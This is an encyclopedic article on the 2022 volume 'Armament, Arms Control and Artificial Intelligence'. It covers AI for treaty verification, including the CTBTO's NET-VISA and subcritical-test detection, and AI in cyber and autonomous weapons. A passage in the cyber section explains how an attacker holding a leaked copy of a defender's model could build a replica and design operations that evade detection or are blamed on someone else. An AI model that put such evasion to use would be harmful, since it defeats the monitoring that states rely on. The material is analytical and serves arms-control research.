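# "Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), edited by Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig

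## The book, its 1987 predecessor and its reception

*Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of fifteen essays on how machine learning affects weapons and the international agreements that limit them. Springer published the 226-page hardcover in October 2022, in the series Studies in Peace and Security, and a paperback a year later. The publisher aims the book at students of international relations, officials and practitioners, and says that people without a computing background can follow it. The subtitle, *The Janus-faced Nature of Machine Learning in the Military Realm*, refers to the editors' thesis that machine learning may make older arms control instruments useless but may also make new ones easier to enforce.

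Niklas Schörnig, one of the two editors of *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, was a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, where he headed a group on emerging technology, order and stability. According to the author note for the 2023 paperback, the other editor, Thomas Reinhold, was a research assistant in Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC), a chair at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Schörnig came to the subject from military robotics and the study of warfare, and Reinhold from the militarisation of cyberspace.

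### Limits, checks and confidence

Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, trade or use of weapons, and the term also takes in agreements to exchange information about them. Verification means checking whether a party to such an agreement keeps it. (Engineers use the same word for checking that a system meets its specification. That activity is better called testing and evaluation, and the title of the book's thirteenth chapter, "No, Not That Verification", plays on the confusion.)

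The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what verification involves. Its members give up chemical weapons altogether. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague oversees the treaty and works with governments to verify it, as the organisation explains in *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges*. Many of the relevant chemicals are dual use, with both civilian and military uses, so banning them would shut down ordinary industry. States instead declare their trade in these chemicals every year, and the declarations should be consistent with each other.

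In *MATCH 2.0*, the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, reports discrepancies in three-quarters of the dual-use transfers that states declared for 2023. A discrepancy may be a clerical error, or it may mean that somebody has diverted a shipment, and an official has to find out which. The remedy the center has been testing is a shared digital ledger, not AI. Still, the task shows why people who work on arms control are interested in software, because much of verification consists of looking for a few suspicious items among a great many innocent ones.

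A confidence-building measure, such as exchanging data or notifying other states of an exercise, requires less than a treaty of this kind. It lowers suspicion without limiting anyone's weapons. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) recall in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states began using such measures in the Cold War, and propose them as one model for managing the risks of military AI today. Because these measures require little of governments, states can agree to them fairly easily, but they can also take part in full and go on building whatever they like.

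### Din's volume of 1987

Schörnig and Reinhold start from an older book, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, which Allan Din edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1987. SIPRI presents it as the first attempt at a broad overview of information technology, and machine intelligence in particular, in the context of international security. Din and thirteen other contributors wrote it when military planners were counting on computers for very ambitious projects, above all the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against ballistic missiles.

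One part of Din's volume covered weapons and strategy, with chapters on the Strategic Computing Programme, on the automated battlefield and, by Herbert Lin, on the software that strategic defence would need. Another part had four chapters on arms control. Torleiv Orhaug wrote about computers in monitoring and verification, Paul Davis about simulations for studying nuclear strategy, and Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour about the game theory of verification. Din's own chapter was on ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control.

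According to Schörnig and Reinhold, Din warned that military AI could lead to control failures and accidental war, but he also saw that it could strengthen arms control. He had therefore made both parts of the 2022 book's argument 35 years earlier. The idea of a treaty that limits AI is harder to find in the 1987 book. None of its twelve chapter titles mentions one, though "Artificial intelligence and disarmament", by Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev, comes close.

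### From written rules to learned ones

The editors see two changes since Din's book appeared. AI was then a niche technology, but by 2022 it had become one of the most influential technologies in civilian and military life and was entering almost every branch of the armed forces. Computing power had also grown. The editors note that an Intel processor from 1985 had 275,000 transistors and a current one has more than three billion, though they add that transistor count alone does not determine a chip's speed.

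The other change, in method, matters more for arms control. An expert system of the 1980s applied rules written by people. A programmer might ask customs specialists what makes a chemical shipment suspicious and turn each answer into a rule. Anyone who doubted the program's result could read the rule behind it. Machine learning fits software to examples, called training data, instead of using written rules. To build a system that recognises missile launchers in aerial photographs, developers collect many photographs, label those that show launchers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The result is a model, which takes a new photograph as input and outputs whether it shows a launcher.

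In an artificial neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress, the adjusting works on numbers called weights. The network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit j adds up the outputs oᵢ of the units that feed it, multiplies each by the weight wᵢⱼ of the connection, and adds a constant bⱼ of its own:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ oᵢ + bⱼ

The unit then applies a fixed function to zⱼ and passes on the result. During training, a procedure called backpropagation compares the network's final answer with the correct one, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. Training of this kind is called supervised learning and needs labelled examples. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning a system learns by trial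 and error from rewards.

The editors contrast the new methods with expert systems that were sophisticated "yet deterministic". The word "deterministic" can mislead, because a trained network with fixed weights will usually also give the same answer to the same input. The difference is that nobody can find the reason for the network's answer by reading its several million weights. *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes the technology as producing an output for an input without letting anyone reconstruct the reasoning in between. This is awkward for a treaty, because a government that faces an accusation will want to know what the accusation is based on.

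Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a model because violations are rare. Suppose that inspectors have records of 10,000 shipments, of which 10 were diverted. A model that never raises an alarm is right 99.9 per cent of the time but finds none of the diversions. Recall, the share of real diversions that the model finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real, are more informative. A model that finds nine of the ten diversions and wrongly flags only one lawful shipment in a hundred has a recall of 90 per cent, but it also raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is roughly eight per cent. Most alarms from even a good model will therefore be false, and people need to check them to avoid accusing lawful shippers.

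### One image, three questions

The editors compare artificial intelligence to Janus, the Roman god with two faces looking in opposite directions, because it both threatens arms control and serves it. The image is useful, but the essays address three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

AI raises three separate questions for arms control. The first is whether it makes weapons faster, more independent of their operators, or harder to trace. The second is how it can help inspectors search satellite pictures, trade records or earthquake data for signs that a state has broken an agreement. The third is whether states could agree to limit the software in a weapon, and whether anyone could check that they had done so. A government could consistently welcome software that helps inspectors in chemical plants and refuse every limit on its own drones. A ban on some class of autonomous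 weapon (a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action) could also rely on inspectors who use no AI.

The last question has the least to do with older arms control, in which inspectors counted objects such as tanks in depots and missiles in silos. A model is a file that its owner can copy. In a 2026 piece on export controls, SIPRI divides the making of a model into four steps: deciding what it is for, gathering and preparing the data, choosing the learning method, and training it until the weights are good enough to go into a product. A regulator could still try to limit any of these steps. Some leave more for an inspector to examine than others, and Reinhold's own proposal, the last essay in the book, depends on what can be measured.

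The editors are not quite neutral between AI's two faces. Schörnig cautiously advocates inspectors' use of AI in a separate paper, *AI for Arms Control*. He complains that "exaggerated hopes as well as unjustified fears" dominate the debate, and says he wants to dispel reservations by describing small projects in which AI helps with verification.

### The fifteen chapters

The book begins with general introductions to AI and arms control. It then goes through the fields of weapon technology, which are weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and emerging technologies, and closes with essays that cut across them. The chapters, with some subtitles left out, are:

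1. Introduction
2. Introduction into Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning
3. The Military Rationale for AI
4. Military AI Applications
5. Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool
6. Verifying the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in a Digitalized World
7. AI and Biological Weapons
8. Doomsday Machines? Nukes, Nuclear Verification and Artificial Intelligence
9. AI, WMD and Arms Control: The Case of Nuclear Testing
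10. Artificial Intelligence in Conventional Arms Control and Military Confidence-building
11. Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence
12. The Impact of Software, Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence on Armament and Arms Control
13. No, Not That Verification
14. Applying Export Controls to AI
15. Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence

The editors wrote the introduction together. Schörnig also wrote chapter 5, and Reinhold wrote chapter 15. Reinhold wrote chapter 11 with Christian Reuter, a colleague at Darmstadt. Reuter-Oppermann and Buxmann wrote the primer on machine learning, and Frank Sauer wrote the chapter on why armed forces want AI.

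No title on the list mentions language models. The book came out in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the contributors were writing about AI that mostly recognised patterns in images, signals and network traffic.

### Reviews, citations and teaching use

No scholarly review of the book has been found, which is common for edited volumes. Attention moved to chatbots within weeks of its publication, which may also have made reviews less likely. The evidence of its use is a handful of later texts, not all of them independent of the people who produced it.

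Reinhold and Reuter reworked their cyber chapter for the 2024 edition of *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, a textbook that Reuter edits, and added a list of learning objectives at the start. Because they reused their own work, its inclusion in the textbook does not show what other scholars think of the chapter.

*Arms control and EDT*, a chapter in Nonproliferation eLearning's online unit on emerging and disruptive technologies, also draws on the book. It cites Reinhold's proposal as one of the good ideas now in circulation, and Schörnig's chapter for experiments with satellite images, open-source pictures and seismic data. It also cites Din's 1987 volume, but describes it as having a single chapter on AI as a tool for arms control, while the volume's table of contents lists a whole part on arms control applications.

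The course material names no author, but one of its sentences matches almost word for word a sentence that Reinhold and Reuter quote from a 2018 text by Schörnig. The sentence gives a range of uses for AI, from combing trade data for signs of weapons proliferation to finding landmines with better ground-penetrating radar. Either Schörnig wrote the chapter or its author drew on his work. The online course uses the sentence to describe help for weapons inspectors, while Reinhold and Reuter, who insert a few words in brackets, use it to describe the military applications of AI.

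Nonproliferation eLearning is more reserved about the benefits of AI for arms control than the book's subtitle might suggest. It reports an internal poll at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states divert nuclear material, in which 86 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI could help with surveillance. The poll measured the staff's expectations rather than any system's performance. The course also raises the question of whether states will accept findings from algorithms they cannot inspect, and recommends software that assists human officials without replacing them. According to the course, new technology will improve arms control considerably but will probably not revolutionise it, and is unlikely to make up for a lack of trust between the parties.

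The clearest citation from outside the editors' circle is a brief one in Ingvild Bode's 2024 survey of research on AI in international relations for the *RUSI Journal*. Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, cites three pages of Sauer's chapter and an article by Michael Horowitz for the point that armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster when they have vast amounts of data to process. She groups the existing scholarship under the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, with no separate heading for the use of AI to verify treaties.

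## AI as a tool for checking treaties: nuclear tests and other cases

Schörnig's chapter surveys what AI could do for inspectors, and the next five chapters cover particular kinds of weapons. His paper *AI for Arms Control* is a shorter version that he says draws heavily on the chapter. In its notes, he also calls a 2019 report by a former student, Nico Lueck, one of the seminal texts on the subject.

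### Proposed uses

Verification cannot guarantee that every violation is detected. Schörnig (2022) gives it two more modest aims: to make cheating more expensive and to warn the other parties while they can still react. AI could help with both by reviewing more material than people can. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, quotes a director of the American National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who estimated in 2017 that reviewing the next 20 years of commercial satellite images by hand would take eight million analysts.

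Many proposals for using AI to check treaties concern images. Software can compare satellite images of a site to detect new buildings, or find the few minutes of a surveillance video in which somebody enters a restricted area. One project used photographs from the website Flickr to train a system that recognises nuclear plants in operation. A team at University College London trained another system to find weapons in X-ray images of sealed freight containers. For text, Schörnig suggests translation software trained on technical vocabulary, because few experts can discuss technical matters in Farsi or Korean. The software could also pick out relevant documents. Export control officials could use AI to look for unusual patterns in shipping and trade routes.

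Many of these projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage in 2022, and at least one was closer to a 1980s expert system than to a trained network. Schörnig mentions a project that trained an AI to tell uranium mills, which nuclear inspectors want to find, from copper mills, which look similar from above. According to Lueck, the system followed a decision tree that people had laid down in advance, based on the individual buildings and the size of the complex.

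Lueck also found no evidence in 2019 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used machine learning to analyse aerial images. The agency's research plan listed the idea, but not as a high priority. Nonproliferation eLearning reports confident answers from the agency's staff poll, but these came out only a year later.

Schörnig argues that in all these uses, AI should only support human inspectors for the foreseeable future. He does not want autonomous verification even as a long-term goal, partly because somebody could use complex software for espionage or manipulation, and he suggests that multinational teams at impartial institutions write the programs. Keeping AI in a supporting role protects better against false alarms than against missed violations, because inspectors who check every alarm can dismiss the false ones but won't see a violation the software overlooks unless somebody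 also searches the material independently.

### Chemical and biological weapons

*Science and Technology for Monitoring and Investigation of WMD Compliance* (Borrett, Hanham and colleagues, 2020), a collection from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, discusses similar ideas for chemical and biological weapons. Jonathan Forman, a former science adviser at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, expects the chemical industry's move to digital records to simplify the declarations that states make under the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also sees a use for software that combines readings from many kinds of remote sensor. Because the output could inform decisions with serious consequences, he wants the organisation to validate such tools before relying on them.

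The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, which makes public sources more important. Trade data has already helped experts assess suspected violations. Gunnar Jeremias, who heads a research group on biological arms control in Hamburg, proposes searching public trade databases for anomalies. He would use the results only alongside other evidence.

### Conventional arms and personal contact

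The Bochum Verification Project, a German research effort, set out lines of microphones and ground sensors up to 200 metres apart to recognise passing military vehicles. The system could tell five tracked and wheeled vehicles apart by engine noise alone, with a success rate of 69 to 98 per cent. Lueck expects machine learning to keep the rate near 98 per cent, even in rain, though he cites no trial that shows it.

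States may not want inspectors to have the best tools. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister, but the negotiators had limited the machine's resolution to protect the missile's design. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members photograph each other's territory from aircraft, capped the resolution at 30 centimetres, although commercial satellites already matched or exceeded that. AI makes such caps harder to set because it can extract more information from a coarse image. An article in War on the Rocks, mainly about agreements on AI itself, points out that better analysis improves detection but also lets inspectors infer more about unrelated secrets.

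In the book's chapter on conventional arms control in Europe, Schaller is more concerned about trust. Schaller sees the best prospects for AI in supporting human judgement, and the biggest risks in poor human oversight, uncritical reliance on the software, and the loss of direct contact between armed forces, which builds trust. If officers stopped visiting each other's barracks because software could count the vehicles from orbit, the count might be more accurate, but that contact would be lost. This objection is strongest for confidence-building measures, because contact is much of their purpose. It is weaker for the nuclear test ban, whose instruments record signals from thousands of kilometres away.

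### How the test-ban network finds an event

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. In *Trustworthy AI Systems*, Tomuta, who was then in charge of software applications at the CTBTO's data centre, counts 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans and 60 that detect infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. Other stations measure radioactivity in the air.

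The data centre first looks for signals at each station separately. Its software compares the average strength of the recording over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio jumps. It also records features such as the time, strength and direction of the arriving wave. One earthquake causes detections at many stations, and often several at each station because different kinds of wave travel at different speeds. Traffic, wind and echoes cause detections too. The next step, called association, is to work out which detections belong to the same event and which belong to none.

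Global Association, a program from the 1990s, has grouped detections into events since 2001. It divides the Earth's surface into cells, tries the combinations of detections that an event in each cell could explain, and uses seismological rules to resolve overlaps between the candidate events. The rules' many settings are difficult to tune. The program produces a first list of events after one hour and better ones after four and six hours. Analysts then review the six-hour list, correcting arrival times, adding signals that the software missed, deleting false events and separating events that it has mixed up. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which goes to the member states.

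### From rules to probabilities

In 2009 the CTBTO invited machine-learning researchers to improve on this. Stuart Russell and Nimar Arora of the University of California at Berkeley developed NET-VISA, a program for the association step. It uses the physics of how waves travel through the Earth and learns the rest from events that analysts have reviewed. For example, it learns how likely each station is to register a signal of a given size and how far real arrival times stray from predictions. The program updates most of these seismic estimates every week from the latest 60 days of the analysts' work.

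NET-VISA then searches for the set of events that best explains the detections. It scores each candidate event *e* by comparing two hypotheses:

score(*e*) = P(*e* happened and caused these detections) / P(*e* did not happen and they are noise or echoes)

The newer program scores candidates using a probability estimated from past data, instead of the older program's hand-tuned rules, and discards those with a low score. Neither program decides whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

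Almost all the events in the training data are natural, which Tomuta identifies as a source of bias. The program also learns where earthquakes usually happen, so it might discount signals from a quiet region where a state has dug a test site. NET-VISA's designers gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. In a rerun of the 2013 data, North Korea's test that year scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and the penalty for its unusual location was only 12.7. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single large explosion. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, planned harder artificial tests, such as an explosion during a nearby series of aftershocks.

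Tomuta also faced complaints that the model "is not physical" and is a "black-box". The CTBTO responded by letting people examine the code, explaining individual events and involving the critics in testing. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that machine learning can give statistical reasons for a conclusion but never, on its own, causal ones. This objection applies less to NET-VISA than to a large neural network, because NET-VISA's learned quantities have physical meanings and an analyst can see which detections support an event. A government accused of a secret test could still dispute the probabilities. The wider processing software is also becoming easier to inspect. The CTBTO's notice for its *IDC SHI Reengineering Alpha Tester Group* meeting (2025) describes an open-source replacement, still under development, that experts from member states can try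 out.

### Measured gains

The cleanest comparison uses 292 events from 2013 whose locations seismologists knew independently to within five kilometres. Le Bras and colleagues counted how many of them appeared in each list, counting a match when a listed event was within two minutes and five degrees of latitude and longitude of the known one.

| List | Known events found, out of 292 | Average location error for the 93 events on all three lists |
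|---|---|---|
| Global Association | 99 | 75 km |
| NET-VISA | 135 | 90 km |
| Analysts | 126 | 19 km |

NET-VISA found over a third more of the known events than the older program and slightly more than the analysts, but it located them less accurately than either. An inspection team needs to know where to look, so the analysts' much smaller location error is a good reason to keep them. Almost half of the known events, 144, were missing from all three lists.

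Results from daily operation were similar. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained 86 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin, and Global Association's contained 70 per cent. This comparison is less independent, since the analysts had worked from both lists. About half of the events on each automatic list did not appear in the bulletin, either because they were false or because too few stations had recorded them. In an earlier trial, two analysts rechecked three days of data with NET-VISA's help. They accepted 42 of the 116 additional events it detected, and six of those were well enough recorded for the bulletin.

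Since January 2018, the analysts have used NET-VISA as a supplement, reviewing the older program's list first and then what NET-VISA adds. In 2019, Le Bras and colleagues named full replacement of the older program as the next step. In 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version that could run the whole sequence of lists (*Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

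SIGVISA, a successor to NET-VISA, analyses the recorded waves themselves instead of a list of detections, so it can use the fact that explosions at one site produce waves of nearly the same shape. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found more events than NET-VISA and Global Association at the same precision, and cut the average location error by a factor of four. However, it was a research system. In *Machine learning, deep learning and high-performance computing*, a keynote at the CTBTO's conference in September 2025, Burnaev still presented the benefits of such techniques as an opportunity.

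The older program detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. Machine learning has added little for explosions of that size, and is useful mainly for detecting smaller events and saving analysts time.

### False alarms and a second check

Nuclear tests are much rarer than diverted shipments, so false alarms would outnumber real ones by even more. Suppose, as an illustration, that a system sorts events into natural ones and suspected nuclear tests. The network records 40,000 natural events in a year, close to the roughly 43,000 that analysts catalogued in 2013, and one state carries out a secret test. The system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of natural events and has a 99 per cent chance of flagging the test. It will raise about 40 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

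0.99 / (0.99 + 40) ≈ 0.024

or about 2 per cent. A government that made an accusation on the strength of one alarm would almost certainly be wrong.

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly change this figure. Independent evidence, such as radioactive traces in the air, would help far more. If a second check ruled out 99 of every 100 false alarms and no real tests, an average of 0.4 false alarms a year would remain, and about 71 per cent of alarms that passed both checks would be real.

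### Tests too small for the network

In late October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The last American nuclear test took place in September 1992 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded that its network can detect any nuclear test explosion anywhere on the planet (CTBTO, 2025). His claim goes further than *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which puts the detection threshold at an explosive force, or yield, of 100 tons of TNT worldwide and lower in some regions.

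The American accusations against Russia and China probably concern much smaller experiments. Nuclear-armed states mostly read the treaty as a ban on any explosive test with a self-sustaining chain reaction. If N is the number of neutrons, then

dN/dt = α(t) N(t)

and the reaction grows when α is positive (a supercritical test) and dies out when α is negative (a subcritical one). States may carry out subcritical tests, and no seismic station can tell the two apart at such low yields.

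De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore studied the radioactive debris that such tests leave behind. The tests take place in a closed steel vessel, and a detector outside it can measure the gamma rays from the debris. A larger yield leaves more fission products, so their gamma lines are stronger relative to those of the leftover plutonium. These ratios also depend on the thickness of the vessel wall, the time since the test and the amount of plutonium, and inspectors may not know any of these.

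The researchers did not expect to get data from real tests, so they simulated 66 million gamma spectra. They varied the unknown conditions, added measurement noise and calculated 82 ratios from each usable spectrum. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, performed best of the six learning methods they compared. They tested it on simulated cases not used in training, and kept noisy copies of the same spectrum together so that near-duplicates could not inflate the score.

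With a limit of one kilogram of TNT, the model was right more than 95 per cent of the time even for yields within 100 grams of the limit. When it estimated the yield, it was off by 12.4 per cent on average. It made most of its mistakes close to the limit. With a limit of ten kilograms, it missed 2 per cent of tests at 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of tests at nine kilograms, so a state that carried out ten permitted tests at nine kilograms could expect one or two false accusations. The model is not entirely a black box, because the researchers could rank the gamma lines by their influence, and about half of the lines were enough for almost the same accuracy in this task.

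All these figures come from simulations, and the model did badly in conditions outside the range of its training data. It also estimates yield, while the accepted standard concerns the sign of α, which leaves no direct trace in the spectrum. In *Developing a machine learning-based verification method for subcritical nuclear tests*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2025) had separated subcritical from supercritical tests with 97 per cent accuracy, but they used only thousands of simulated spectra and had not yet tried more varied conditions. In the 2026 paper they suggest that states consider a yield limit instead, which inspectors could check more easily, but they are unsure whether it would restrain countries that already have advanced weapons programmes.

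Inspectors would also need access to the vessel. Short-notice inspections under the treaty cannot begin until it enters into force (Arms Control Association, 2025). Eight key states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Inspectors have also had few chances for full-scale practice. The exercise planned for Namibia in 2026 is the first of its kind since 2014, according to CTBTO (2026).

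## AI in cyber and autonomous weapons: why limits become harder

Armed forces, like treaty inspectors, have more data than people can review. Bode, drawing on Sauer's chapter, gives this as the reason for military AI. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* adds that robotic weapons are comparatively cheap, can operate around the clock and could reduce a country's own casualties. They could also attack in coordinated swarms. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, imagined "wolfpacks" of unmanned vessels hunting submarines.

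Competition also makes limits harder. Fischer's chapter compares the emerging capabilities of different countries. In an interview with *International Reports* about the risks of weapons that act faster than people can follow, Sauer describes the resulting security dilemma, in which a government that cannot be sure its opponent won't build autonomous weapons decides to build them too. Sauer doubts that any country could keep a lead for long, because most of the technology comes from civilian industry and spreads faster than stealth aircraft did. The most advanced countries would therefore gain most from common limits. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits, but concedes that states find the benefits hard to give up.

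### More data and less time

*Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2022) examines this pressure in cyber weapons, which are software made to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's computer systems. Its main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged an Iranian enrichment plant by secretly changing settings in its control software. Reinhold and Reuter consider such destructive attacks rare. Most known state operations were espionage, political influence campaigns or attacks on minor systems.

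Reinhold and Reuter base their forecast on the growing number of networked devices. Every new device gives attackers another way in and produces more data for defenders to search, and defenders have to react almost at once. People are too slow for this, so software must either filter the data for them or make the decision itself. In the extreme case, one side's software blocks the other side's attack and no human takes part. Reinhold and Reuter see an early sign of this in MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme that Edward Snowden disclosed. AI also fits easily into cyber weapons, because many of them consist of interchangeable modules. Developers can train and test the AI cheaply in artificial networks where they control every detail.

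Time pressure is a stronger reason to automate defence than to automate attack. A defender cannot choose when an attack comes, but the planners of an operation like Stuxnet can spend months preparing it. Attackers have other reasons to use AI, such as saving skilled labour, and these leave more room for human approval.

### Explaining a decision to an opponent

Reinhold and Reuter also fear that nobody will be able to say why the software acted. Explainable AI, which develops methods for showing why a system produced a given output, offers two approaches. Ad-hoc explanation lets operators follow the reasoning while the system is deciding, and post-hoc explanation lets them reconstruct it afterwards. In 2022, Reinhold and Reuter considered both largely theoretical. They also argued that ad-hoc explanation is incompatible with extremely short response times.

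An operator can use an explanation to stop a wrong decision only if

t(decision) + t(explanation) + t(human review) ≤ T

where T is the time before a response comes too late. Faster computers reduce the first two terms, but a person still needs seconds or minutes to read and judge an explanation. If malware spreads in less than a second, the authors are right. In an operation that takes hours or days, the conflict disappears and a commander could review every important step. Two of their other worries apply at any speed. Operators rarely know what training data the developers used, and they may follow a machine's suggestion because they feel they have no real influence over it. In their 2024 textbook version, Reinhold and Reuter add that biases in the training data are hard to spot.

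The problem could become dangerous between two states close to war. If one state's software acted automatically, its leaders might be unable to explain the action to the other side, and so lose a way to calm the crisis. Reinhold and Reuter call this scenario unlikely, but point to the debate about AI in nuclear arsenals to show how serious the consequences could be. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, discuss the related prospect of AI in decisions to go to war.

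A post-hoc explanation would be enough for a telephone call between governments if it came within hours and the other side believed it. Governments have always been able to lie about their actions, but with AI, even an honest government might not know the explanation.

### Who carried out the attack

Attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, is already slow and uncertain in cyberspace because attackers can copy or alter digital traces to mislead investigators. It matters legally, since a state that wants to use force in self-defence has to know who attacked it. Reinhold and Reuter expect AI to make attribution less certain. Software that analyses an incident may identify the wrong attacker because of poor training, biased input or planted evidence.

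If an attacker obtains the defender's model or the data used to build it, for example through a leak, they can build a replica and calculate how the original will respond to a given input. They could then design an operation that the defender's software either fails to detect or attributes to somebody else. This assumes that the model doesn't change after release. Regular updates would reduce the risk, but they would also make the software harder for others to check.

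### Code that nobody can usefully count

Unlike a tank, software has no fixed location, and its owner can spread copies across several data centres. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that AI has few measurable quantities that a treaty could limit. Even an exact count of copies would be of little use, because the owner can make a thousand more from one. Inspectors would also struggle to tell military systems from civilian ones except by their declared purpose. Reinhold and Reuter suggest controls on training data as a possible starting point, and in the closing chapter Reinhold looks for physical quantities that inspectors could measure.

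### How AI could help control cyber weapons

The second half of the chapter is more hopeful. States might use AI to track the spread of cyber weapons, a use the chapter describes as unexplored. People who reuse attack code nearly always change it slightly, so searching for exact copies fails. A trained model could instead estimate how closely a new program resembles a known weapon. Inspectors would still need samples, which mostly come to light after someone has used the weapon.

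Similar methods could help with attribution. Military cyber units build up their own tools and habits over years, and AI might notice similarities in style that the attackers did not know they had left. Security analysts already compare code in this way. How much a match proves depends on how easily others can fake it. Suppose that investigators consider states A and B equally likely culprits, and that code resembling A's turns up in 90 per cent of A's attacks and 10 per cent of B's. If they find such code, the probability that A is responsible is

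0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent

If B plants A's code in half of its attacks, and the planted code matches as often as A's own, matches will turn up in 50 per cent of B's attacks. The probability that A is responsible then drops to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. The style of the code will also be weaker evidence of who is responsible if units in several countries use the same commercial AI model to write it.

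The most original suggestion uses the black-box nature of AI models for inspections. States do not want to show inspectors their secrets, so inspectors need devices that reveal as little as possible. A model could examine a program and report only whether it is a weapon. To guard against tampering, the parties would record a digital seal, a long number calculated from the model's file. If anyone changed the file, repeating the calculation would produce a different number.

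A seal shows that the file has not changed, but not that the model was any good in the first place or that the inspected state submitted the right program. The parties would probably want to examine the model before trusting it. The chapter's argument about replicas implies that what they learned would help a cheat to design a weapon that passes. The chapter presents these ideas as outlines and predicts further difficulties in practice.

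### Autonomous weapons and human control

Reinhold and Reuter think the cyber debate can learn from the longer-running debate about autonomous weapons, the subject of Dahlmann's chapter. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) describe consensus in that debate on the concept of human control, but uncertainty about how to put it into practice. Dahlmann (2023) later brought the subject before a committee of the German parliament as a matter of humanitarian arms control.

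Sauer proposes that the degree of human control should depend on the situation. A machine may intercept incoming projectiles by itself, because a person would be too slow. In a planned attack that may kill people, a human should choose the targets and bear the legal responsibility. Sauer gives the example of a Kalashnikov gun turret that uses image recognition. It would probably have trouble telling soldiers from civilians, and would almost certainly fail to recognize that a soldier was surrendering.

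This approach regulates what soldiers do with a weapon, so compliance is hard to check. Two drones may look identical and differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval, and an update could quickly turn one into the other. Sauer contrasts this with nuclear treaties, under which inspectors can count warheads and delivery systems, and says that nobody has yet researched the alternatives enough for a final verdict.

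### Testing a weapon and checking a treaty

"No, Not That Verification" takes its title from the confusion between testing a weapon and verifying compliance with a treaty. Engineers who test a weapon have full access to it and usually want to find its faults. Treaty verification, the subject of *AI Verification*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, deals with a party that may have something to hide. The two checks can give opposite results, since an autonomous weapon that never misses would still break a treaty that banned it, and an unreliable weapon under full human control might be legal. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) add in *Verification in Cyberspace* that every verification regime depends on states' political acceptance of the agreed measures, which testing cannot provide.

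Learning systems are also hard to test for their makers. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 perfect tests, the system could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real operations. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a drone tested on typical regional clothing. In use it kills civilians because it misreads one traditional pattern from a particular angle. Kwik wants armed forces to report such failures quickly and correct for them so that they do not happen again.

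Others agree that one round of testing is not enough. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) calls for continuing evaluation as developers refine a system. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy warns in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* that simulation alone can miss hidden faults. But every correction creates a new problem for treaty inspectors, because the software they examined in spring may no longer be in use by autumn.

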